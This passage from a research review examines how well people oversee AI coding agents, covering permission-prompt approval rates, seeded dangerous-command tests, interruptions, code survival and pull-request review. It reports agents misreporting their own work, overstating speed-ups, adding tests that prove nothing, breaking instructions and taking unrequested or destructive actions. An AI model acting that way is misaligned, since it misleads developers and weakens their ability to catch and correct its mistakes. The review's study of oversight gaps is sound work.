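Here the rejection rate r is 3%. The error rate e is the share of prompts that users should refuse, and Anthropic has not published it. By the bounds on c and f, the 97% approval rate rules out a perfect catch rate only if e is above 3%.

| Share of prompts that deserve refusal (e) | Possible catch rate (c) | Possible false rejection rate (f) |
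|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 to 100% | 2.9 to 3.0% |
| 1% | 0 to 100% | 2.0 to 3.0% |
| 3% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 3.1% |
| 10% | 0 to 30% | 0 to 3.3% |

The true share is probably near the top of the table. Anthropic says that most prompts are likely to be for safe, routine commands. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This suggests that e may be small, but 0.8% is not an estimate of e, because users want many of those emails sent and a reversible action can still be wrong.

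Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are dangerous. Users would have a 97% approval rate whether they refused all 100 and 2,900 harmless commands, or none of the 100 and 3,000 harmless commands. The high approval rate alone therefore doesn't support Anthropic's inference that users click reflexively. If dangerous prompts are rare, the log does show that users seldom block harmless commands, refusing only 2 to 3% of them.

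### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic also measured the catch rate with a seeded test. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

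The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including all but six of the 143 that the testers refused.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who met it after 50 or more prompts. This fits alert fatigue, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position was random. If it wasn't, the late group could have included more people who click quickly, which would explain some of the drop.

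Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which makes the 13.6% harder to interpret. If they refused them about as often as real users refuse ordinary prompts, around 3% of the time, then early in a session they were five or six times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a harmless one, so they were not clicking entirely blindly. After 50 prompts they would be less than twice as likely to, and the prompt would hardly work as a check.

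Developers tend to describe themselves as more attentive than the people in Anthropic's test were. When Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The survey and the test covered different people, and careful readers may be overrepresented in a survey about permissions. Still, if half the people Anthropic tested had read every prompt carefully, far more than 13.6% should have stopped at a clearly dangerous command.

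### How far the test carries over to real work

The main weakness of the test is that the testers were paid to work in somebody else's environment and had nothing of their own at risk. A tester who guessed that a destructive command could do no real harm there had little reason to refuse it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Real users protecting their own code could plausibly do much better than 13.6%.

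Other features of the test tend to raise the catch rate. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The command was clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes by agents look reasonable, such as deleting branches on a shared server after a request to tidy up. Every session also contained a dangerous command. Such commands are probably far rarer in ordinary work, which could lower the catch rate there even further.

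The testers' background also matters. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but a chart caption quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) calls them paid developers. Someone who seldom uses a command line might not recognise a dangerous command even after reading it, and showing them fewer prompts would not fix that lack of knowledge.

Finally, Anthropic designed the test, chose the commands and published the result in an article arguing that its automated check should replace the prompts, and a low human score helped that argument. This is no reason to dismiss the figure, but the exact 13.6% deserves less confidence than the general finding that many people approve dangerous commands. Willison, a programmer with no stake in the product, finds it easy to believe that people tire of confirming things.

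Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was about as serious as deleting rows from a live database. So some harmful actions do get past users in practice, but the 6.3% can't be turned into a rate for ordinary work because these sessions were flagged in advance.

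### Two tests with higher catch rates

People do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026), working independently of Anthropic, had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and only 5.9% of the necessary ones.

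How many people caught an unrequested action depended heavily on the action. Only 4 of the 34 people refused a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 27 refused a public post announcing that the user was travelling. The call was arguably helpful, so counting every approval of it as a missed error is a bit harsh.

The second test, described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, is a browser game. Players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are threats. Over some 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats. But players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, which are roughly the kind that Anthropic's testers nearly always approved.

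| Test | Share of actions to refuse | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 testers | one prompt per session | 13.6% | not reported |
| Yan, 34 people approving every action | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| scalex.dev, browser game | about 34% | about 66% | 43 to 59% for three harmless commands |

The game is informal and nobody screened the players, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. Players expected threats, met them constantly and lost nothing real by refusing. Their vigilance also led them to reject safe commands. For example, 45% refused a routine command that clears out old build files. A developer who refused routine commands all day would probably turn the prompts off.

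Knowing that threats existed did not help players much when the danger was hidden. The dangerous command they missed most often ran a script with a harmless-sounding name, and 64.7% of players approved it. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server. Most players had apparently not read the history or had not understood it.

Showing people fewer prompts may not make them more careful either. A second group in Yan's experiment first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw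 and Yan recruited some of this group later. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already made the important decisions.

### Interruptions in place of approvals

Instead of approving each action, a user can let an agent run, watch what it does and interrupt when something looks wrong. In a February 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic found that users move toward this approach as they gain experience with Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

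More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions behind them. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic thinks people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. In its view, a fall in manual approvals is not alarming, because effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters. Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its later seeded test supports at least that conclusion, since people who had to approve every action caught little.

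The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence that experienced users are watching closely. The rise is small. Experienced users still let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and The Decoder, a news site, summed up the finding by saying that they "don't intervene much more often". Some of the rise may also come from interruptions replacing refusals, without any change in attention. A user who approves actions by hand can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but a user on auto-approval has to interrupt it.

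Longer turns would have a similar effect. In Anthropic's June study, each instruction led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. Expertise in a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, but if new and experienced users differed in the same way, new users would interrupt about once per 100 actions (5% of turns, 5 actions each) and experienced users about 0.75 times (9% of turns, 12 actions each). Experienced users would then interrupt nearly twice as often per turn but a quarter less often per action.

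The experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Anthropic itself mentions two other possibilities, that experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more human input and that the product's default settings push new users toward approving by hand.

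### Why users interrupt

The reasons for interrupting say more than the rate does. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions into groups:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
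| To change the requirements | 5% |

Corrections are the largest group of interruptions, so users do catch some of the agent's mistakes by interrupting. But this group also includes people adding a fact they had forgotten to mention, and at least 19% of interruptions had nothing to do with an error. None of the listed reasons is specifically about stopping a dangerous action, though the list doesn't cover the remaining third of interruptions, which could include such cases.

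Like a rejection rate, an interruption rate depends on how often the agent goes wrong. At Anthropic, for example, the average number of human interventions in staff members' Claude Code sessions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff presumably intervened less because the agent needed less help, not because they had stopped paying attention. Likewise, a rising rate among experienced customers could mean that they have more mistakes to correct. Developers' interruptions and pushback in open-source sessions are hard to interpret for the same reason.

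A proper test of Anthropic's reading requires identifying when somebody should have stepped in and counting how often users did. The February study did not measure this, but it did estimate how often a person was involved at all, using actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Claude classified 73% of these actions as having some human involvement. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are upper limits, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. They also count any involvement, whether or not the person checked the action.

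Surveys give mixed support to the idea that supervision has changed form. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said that they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, but 40.2% said that they let it run with little active monitoring. Respondents could give both answers. Wu and colleagues looked at whether developers who grant agents more autonomy compensate by using other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. They compared autonomy in 11 kinds of work with the use of ten safeguards, and none of the 110 pairs showed a reliable link. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review when prompts appeared.

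Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who delegate more freely also run into more problems.

In the laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 participants resolved 28 of 71 hidden defects in an agent's code, and those who used agents often did no better than the rest. Beginners in the programming language resolved 17% of the defects, while advanced programmers resolved 57%. The amount of typing and mouse movement did not differ between the defects people resolved and those they missed. When they succeeded, however, they took nearly twice as long and spent a larger share of the time not typing, presumably because they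 were reading or thinking, which a log of interruptions would mostly miss.

Even a user who watches an agent closely can't always stop it in time. If the agent heads in the wrong direction, the user can interrupt it and lose a few minutes of work, but a command that deletes files may finish before the user has read it. Permission prompts at least appear before the agent acts, although most people in Anthropic's test approved the dangerous action.

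## How much agent-written code developers keep, correct or discard

After a coding agent edits a project's files, the developer can change or delete the new code before committing it (saving it to the project's permanent history). Any approval of the agent's individual actions happens earlier, and colleagues usually review the code later. A commit records the code the developer kept but not the agent's code that they discarded, so measuring how much of the agent's code survives also requires a log of the session.

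*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset from Stanford, combines the two. Its developers use Entire, a tool that saves their sessions with coding agents alongside the resulting commits, and they agreed to make these logs public. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories (each a project's code and its history). These developers are early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Developers working on private company code may behave differently.

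### Two ways to count what survives

To find out which lines survived, the researchers replay all the agent's edits in order. After each edit, they compare the file with its previous state and tag each line as the agent's or already there. They then check which of the agent's lines appear in the commit.

In the September release, developers committed 59.4% of all the lines that agents wrote, or 65.4% of the lines that remained when the agents finished. The second figure is higher because it excludes lines that the agents replaced while they were working.

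The higher figure leaves out many of the user's corrections along with the agent's false starts, because agents typically rewrite their code after the user has complained about it. This makes it a less fair measure of the developer's decision than it might seem.

| | April 2026 release | September 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 205 | 707 |
| Kept, out of all lines the agent wrote | 44.3% | 59.4% |
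| Kept, out of the lines the agent left behind | 50.3% | 65.4% |
| Security findings per 1,000 lines, agent wrote nearly everything | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Security findings per 1,000 lines, shared code | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Security findings per 1,000 lines, human-only code | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Survival was much lower in the April release, which had about 6,000 sessions. The September release includes those sessions, so survival in the ones added since was presumably well above 59.4%. Agents may have improved, but the mix of users and tools also changed, with Claude Code's share of sessions falling from 85% to 68.8%. Developers may also have kept more code because they checked it less. The survival rate alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

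Both figures are probably too high, because a developer who abandons the agent's work entirely never commits the log of that session. Code that the developer moves or reworks can count as deleted, which lowers the figures, but this error seems small. When Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand, 92 of the deleted passages did not reappear in the commit in any form.

### More code kept, and more security findings

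In 41.1% of sessions, agents wrote at least 99% of the committed lines, which Baumann and colleagues call vibe coding. In 33.9%, the person and the agent both contributed, and in 25.0% the person wrote all the committed code. People in this last group mostly used the agent for other tasks, such as explaining code or finding bugs, though the group would also include a developer who discarded everything the agent wrote.

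Counting early drafts, developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 55.9% in shared sessions. The researchers also ran Semgrep, which searches code for patterns associated with security flaws, on each project before and after every commit. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 new findings per 1,000 lines, about 3.2 times the rate for shared code.

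Developers kept more of the code, yet it contained more security findings. This would be expected if they had checked it less, but not if they had kept it because it was better. Baumann and colleagues note, however, that more code could have survived either because users scrutinized it less or because it better matched what they wanted.

Less scrutiny is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Let e and c be the error rate and catch rate as before, counting a line with a finding as an error and its removal before the commit as a catch, and let s be the share of all the agent's lines that the developer keeps. The rate of findings in the kept code is then

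e·(1 − c) / s

If e is the same in both kinds of session, the share of flawed lines that get through, 1 − c, must be 3.2 × 65.0/55.9 ≈ 3.7 times as high when the agent writes nearly everything. That share can't exceed 100%, so it can be at most 27% in shared sessions. Developers in shared sessions would then have removed at least 73% of the flawed lines, although they discarded only 44% of the agent's lines overall. This calculation is rough because it ignores the lines that people wrote themselves in shared sessions. Still, catching that many flaws would be difficult because they are often hard to see, so the agents probably also wrote riskier code when they wrote nearly everything.

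The type of work may be one reason. One Semgrep rule produced 33% of the new findings across the dataset. It flags automated build scripts that refer to an outside component by a version label, because somebody could later point that label at different code. An agent that sets up a whole project will probably write more of these scripts than one that helps with an existing file. In the April release, commits written almost entirely by agents also removed old findings at more than six times the rate of shared commits, which suggests that the agents' commits involved more security-sensitive code.

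How the researchers grouped the sessions also complicates the survival comparison. If a developer rewrites 2 of an agent's 100 lines by hand, the agent's share falls to 98% and the session counts as shared. Hand corrections therefore move sessions out of the group with high survival, so part of the gap between 65.0% and 55.9% comes from how the groups are defined. Deletions don't have this effect, because a developer who deletes 40 lines and adds none still commits code written entirely by the agent.

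A better test would be to also run Semgrep on the discarded code. If developers were catching security flaws, the discarded code should contain more findings per line than the kept code, and the difference should be larger in shared sessions. Even then, the result would cover only a small part of what can go wrong. Semgrep misses most ordinary bugs, some of its findings are not real vulnerabilities, and the rate is only 0.47 findings per 1,000 lines. The ratio reported as 3.2 was also above 5 in the April release, so its exact size deserves little weight.

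### How often developers object

In the September release, developers sent a message correcting the agent, refusing its work or reporting a failure in 45.7% of turns, and interrupted it in 4.5%. In the April release, they pushed back with such messages in about 39% of turns whether or not the agent wrote nearly all the code, so people who leave the writing to an agent aren't just accepting whatever it produces. They may be judging the program by running it, which would reveal a broken button but not a security hole.

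Pushback doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. A user who writes "actually, let's do X instead" counts as pushing back, even if the agent did exactly what they first asked. Users often interrupt to change direction too. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and ask to start work, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all its actions. This fits with Claude Code users rejecting 39% of plans.

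The pushback figure also depends on how accurately a language model sorted the messages. On 100 messages that two of the researchers had labelled, it correctly told pushback from other messages 79% of the time. If its error rate is the same across the whole dataset, the true share could be anywhere from about 25%, if every error is a false alarm, to 67%, if every error is a miss. The true share is probably well inside that range, because some false alarms and misses will cancel out. The count of interruptions is more reliable because the session log records them directly.

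For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, and the developer objected. A second pass discarded 46% of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human checkers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine. *SWE-chat* supplied 5,785 of the sessions, so the two studies are not independent.

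By this stricter standard, something went wrong about once in every 20 developer messages in command-line sessions. The pushback rate was much higher, at around 40%. Part of the gap may arise because one episode can involve several complaints, but its size suggests that much of the pushback is ordinary steering.

| What the agent did | Share of episodes in code editors | Share of episodes on the command line |
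|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Wrote faulty code | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misreported its own work | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or problem | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a malformed command or similar | 2.1% | 4.3% |

An episode can appear in more than one row. Developers complained about broken instructions and misread intentions more often than about faulty code, but the study would miss many bugs, because a developer who fixes a bug by hand or rejects the code without comment leaves no complaint for the model to find. Most people will complain about an ignored instruction, because they want the agent to follow it next time.

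Misreporting matters particularly for review, because developers who rely on the agent's summary instead of checking the result would miss it. In a typical case, the agent reports that a feature works or a test has passed, and the developer's next message shows otherwise. The study's count includes only the false reports that somebody noticed.

In 90.5% of episodes the developer lost only effort or trust, and in 8.4% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. The damage was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes, such as when the agent deleted work that the developer had not yet committed.

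Tang and colleagues counted an agent's error as an episode only if the developer objected to it. They could see a resolution in only 9.3% of episodes. In most of the others, the developer may have moved on without confirming that the fix worked. Among the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.5%, the developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. The definition of an episode nearly guarantees this result, because it excludes any bug that an agent noticed and fixed before anybody complained. The percentages are therefore not strong evidence that agents rely on people to catch their mistakes.

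### Experienced developers accept more

Suproteem Sarkar's *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025) covers 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations that use Cursor. According to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's summary of the study, developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code 6% more often. The difference remained after Sarkar adjusted for role, sector and seniority. With autocomplete, less experienced workers accepted suggestions more often.

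The most likely explanation is that the two tools require different skills. Experienced programmers often already know what to type, so they have less use for autocomplete. An agent works from instructions, and people who know the project can write better ones. Experienced developers were somewhat more likely to have the agent plan before writing code, and developers who did this accepted more of its code. If better instructions lead to fewer wrong suggestions, developers can accept more code without becoming less careful. This explanation is consistent with Anthropic's finding that Claude Code does more work per instruction for people with more expertise in the task.

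But designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and they are unlikely to be better judges of it. They may ask for simpler changes or be satisfied once the page looks right, and some may be unable to tell whether the code is sound. Any of these could also affect the comparison between experienced and inexperienced developers, who choose their own tasks.

Sarkar also looked at reverts, in which a team undoes a change already merged into its shared code. After the agent became Cursor's default way of generating code, merges rose by 39% at 24 organisations with access to it, relative to 8 without. The share of merges that teams reverted did not change significantly over the following six months. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) adds that the share of bug fixes fell.

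This is some evidence that the extra code was not obviously bad, but with only 8 organisations for comparison, the study could have missed a moderate change in reverts. Even at a constant revert rate, 39% more merges would mean 39% more reverts. Teams also tend to revert changes that visibly break something, while a security flaw or clumsy design can stay in place for years. Because the study compares organisations, it can't show whether the extra code that experienced developers accepted was as good as the rest.

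Damage that builds up gradually may be more common. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor with projects that did not. Adoption raised the number of warnings from automated code checkers by 30.3% and the complexity of the code by 41.6%. Part of these increases could come from having more code. Neither problem would necessarily lead a team to revert a change.

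Developers are also asking agents to help with the checking. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, which Melas-Kyriazi wrote for Cursor, describes a later study of 500 companies, conducted with Sarkar. Requests for code review grew by 51% between July 2025 and March 2026. Messages per user grew by 44% overall, so review's share of requests rose only slightly.

### Experts on their own projects

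*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the research organisation METR with 16 developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they were very well placed to judge an agent's code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. When it was, most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

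Developers in the trial accepted less than 44% of the code the AI generated. Most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning its output. The acceptance rate isn't directly comparable with the survival rate in *SWE-chat*, because a developer can accept code in the editor and then rewrite it before the commit. It also doesn't contradict Sarkar's result, since the trial had no inexperienced developers for comparison and its projects were unusually large and strict about quality.

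The trial gives better evidence about the finished code than an acceptance rate alone would. The developers submitted their work to their projects' normal review, and Becker and colleagues found that its quality was similar with and without AI, as was the time spent on changes after review. So the developers seem to have rejected or repaired most of the AI's worse output before submitting it. The checking was time-consuming, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers believed it had saved them time. The researchers found signs that the AI's unreliability, the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of those projects all contributed to the delay.

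Those models are now old, and METR's follow-up reports no new acceptance rate. METR (2026) began the new experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, but an increasing share of developers refused to work without AI, even when paid. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The experiment therefore lacks some of the people and tasks that rely most on agents, and METR considers its estimate of the time AI saves unreliable. *SWE-chat* has roughly the opposite bias because it includes only people who had already chosen to use a coding agent and record what it did.

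## Who reviews pull requests from coding agents, and what they check

A pull request is a set of code changes that its author asks a project to adopt. It shows which lines would change, usually alongside the results of automated tests. Other people can comment on it, request changes or approve it, and then someone either merges it into the project's shared code or closes it. In many teams, this is the formal checkpoint where someone other than the author looks at new code. Coding agents can now be authors or reviewers.

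In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that 75% of the company's new code is AI-generated and approved by engineers (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in the fall of 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The 75% figure indicates roughly how much AI-written code engineers now have to review, but it doesn't measure how much they corrected or rejected before approving the rest.

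### Who does the reviewing

Most of the evidence comes from open-source projects, because their pull requests are public. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares 9,616 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub, with 5,574 human ones from the same repositories. Reviewers commented on 71% of the agents' pull requests and 65% of the humans'. Of the agent pull requests with a review, 58% had only AI reviewers, 8% had only human reviewers and 34% had both.

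It is easier to compare the two groups as shares of all pull requests, reviewed or not:

| Reviewers | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| AI and humans | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| Humans only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. The share of human-only reviews was low for the agents' code because when people commented on it, an AI reviewer had usually commented too.

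About 26% of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, for example to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Excluding these instructions and commands to other automated tools, people wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent pull requests and 74 per 100 human ones. These counts still include comments such as "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

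The comments are weak evidence that people examine agents' code less closely. A reviewer who reads the code and finds a bug may just tell an agent to fix it, but would describe the bug to a colleague. The study also counts a pull request as unreviewed if somebody approved it without commenting.

The choice of repositories affects these figures even more. Across all the popular repositories in the collection, 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review. Without the pull requests in the comparison, the share rises to 74% of 23,980. Many of the unreviewed ones probably come from developers who run an agent on their own project and have no colleague to review the result.

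In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed a different set of GitHub projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent pull requests these projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for human-written pull requests, which held steady at about 14%.

The two studies' results differ almost as much for code written by people as for code written by agents. Duma and colleagues found that 69% of human pull requests had no human reviewer, compared with 14% in Agarwal and colleagues' study. A gap that wide must come mostly from which projects the researchers sampled and what they counted as a review. Agarwal and colleagues looked only at merged pull requests, while Duma and colleagues included those that projects closed or left open. The AIDev data also date from 2025, so they would miss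 most of the later decline.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that their results can reverse depending on the definitions used. The developer who started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests, whereas 21.5% of human ones had no independent examination of this kind. That developer didn't write the code, so they are doing more than proofreading their own work, but they chose the task and presumably want it finished. Agent pull requests get more independent review than human ones if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

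Projects also merged agent pull requests several times faster and discussed them less, even per line of code. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of unreviewed code fell, and they contrast this with Yu and colleagues' finding that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true if more agent pull requests now have a human reviewer but each reviewer looks less carefully.

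### Why agents' pull requests merge less often

Merge rates vary greatly between agents. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that projects merged 71.5% of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the AIDev dataset's popular repositories. The rate was 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex, 53.8% for Cognition's Devin and 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot agent.

Part of this variation comes from who can merge the pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 performance fixes, which are changes meant to make a program run faster or use fewer resources, such as memory. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests from the developer's own account, and the same developer usually merges them. Of 306 fixes merged this way, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written comment from a person. Copilot and Devin open pull requests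 from their own accounts, so someone else has to decide whether to merge them.

A high merge rate for Codex may therefore just mean that its users decide whether to accept the code before they open the pull request. Developers can also discard an agent's code before committing it, and that code never reaches pull request review.

Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all by Devin, with 953 human ones from the first half of 2025 in five repositories. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the humans'. The gap was nearly the same for performance fixes alone, at 40% and 79%.

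| | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Third party reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% |
| Third party approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% |

Once a third party had approved a pull request, it was about equally likely to be merged whether an agent or a human wrote it. Reviewers are more selective with agents' code and approve less of it, but that explains only part of the gap in merge rates. Pull requests that were approved and then merged make up 33% of the agents' total (35% × 95%) and 51% of the humans'. Those merged without approval make up 8% and 29%. By this rough split of the table's figures, about 18 points of the 39-point gap arise at approval, and the other 21 come from code that no third party had approved. In most of those human cases, the author merged their own work, which Devin can't do.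 Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the agents have a slightly higher merge rate, at 39% to 35%.

Lower approval doesn't necessarily mean the code was worse. In one of the five repositories, crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some results. AI reviewers posted a comment two minutes later, but nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days of inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change within seven minutes, and it was merged seven minutes after that. Two other performance fixes by agents in the same repository followed the same pattern.

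These three look like false rejections, although no person may ever have decided to reject them. The crewAI comments also inflate the review figures. Of the repository's 283 agent pull requests, 162 had no third-party comment except one of these AI-written reviews, posted from a maintainer's account. (Maintainers are the people who run a project.)

Across the full set of performance fixes, a project's past merge rate for agent pull requests was a better predictor of whether a fix was merged than anything the researchers measured about the fix itself. Projects that had merged at most 40% of their earlier agent pull requests merged 33% of the new fixes, while those that had merged over 90% merged 84%. Whether a fix came with tests or a speed measurement made no detectable difference to its chances of being merged.

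This could mean that some maintainers accept or refuse agents' work as a matter of policy. They may also have learned from experience how good the agents are on their project. They also seem to respond to something in the code, because fixes that replaced existing lines were merged more often than fixes that mostly added new ones. Qi and colleagues gave an AI model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, without revealing the outcomes. When choosing which fix to merge, the model picked the one the project had merged in 33 pairs. It often described the rejected fix as adding more machinery. This suggests that a careful reader could often tell which fix had been merged, but it doesn't show that the maintainers read the fixes carefully.

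Nachuma and Zibran found more direct signs of checking when they read 60 pull requests. In 32 of them, reviewers gave specific feedback and the agent revised its code in response, and 30 of these merged. None of the other 28 merged. Ten failed over a disagreement about design and seven because the work was incomplete, but only two because the code was incorrect or failed its automated checks. Reviewers may have caught many more bugs than that, because when the agent fixes a bug that a reviewer points out, the pull request merges and is counted as a success in the merge rate.

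### Speed-ups that few reviewers measured

Performance fixes are useful for studying review because anybody can test the claimed improvement by running the old and new code. Of 480 rejected fixes, 61% had no stated reason for the rejection. Reviewers questioned the benefit in 6% and asked for a measurement in 3%.

Questioning the agent could be very effective. In one pull request, Copilot proposed storing some frequently used data in a graphics program to avoid repeated lookups. A reviewer asked what this would save in practice, and Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described". The pull request closed four hours after it opened.

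Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged fixes to find out how many worked. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three made the program faster but by less than that, and nine made no significant difference or slowed it down. The failure rate among all merged fixes may be lower, because the researchers chose fixes that were easy to build and run in isolation, which favours small changes whose gains can easily disappear. Reviewers might also have accepted some of these fixes as harmless tidying even if they doubted the speed-up.

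Fourteen of the 30 merged fixes changed what the program did in ways that their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of these, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs that it was supposed to handle and that had worked with the old code. For example, one fix sped up a lookup, but the lookup could no longer find an entry if the entries had been added in descending order.

The tests that came with the fixes would not have helped much. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests ran on the old code, they passed there too, so they couldn't show that the fix had improved anything. One rejected fix included a test requiring a function to finish within 100 milliseconds. The old version took about 41 microseconds, so the test would pass unless the function became more than 2,000 times slower.

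Sometimes reading the code might have been enough to catch a mistake. The owner of an audio library merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to save the results of a calculation and reuse them if the audio had not changed. But it never recorded which audio the results belonged to, so the program kept repeating the calculation.

The researchers also re-ran 23 rejected fixes whose authors had reported a measurement. The claimed improvement held up in 6, partly held up in 4 and failed in 13. Qi and colleagues warn against concluding that maintainers were catching the bad fixes, even though more of the merged ones held up, because they chose and tested the two groups differently. They ran the merged fixes many more times, at three workload sizes, and judged them by another standard. Measuring how often maintainers catch bad fixes would require testing a random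 sample of merged and rejected fixes in the same way.

### What stands behind an approval

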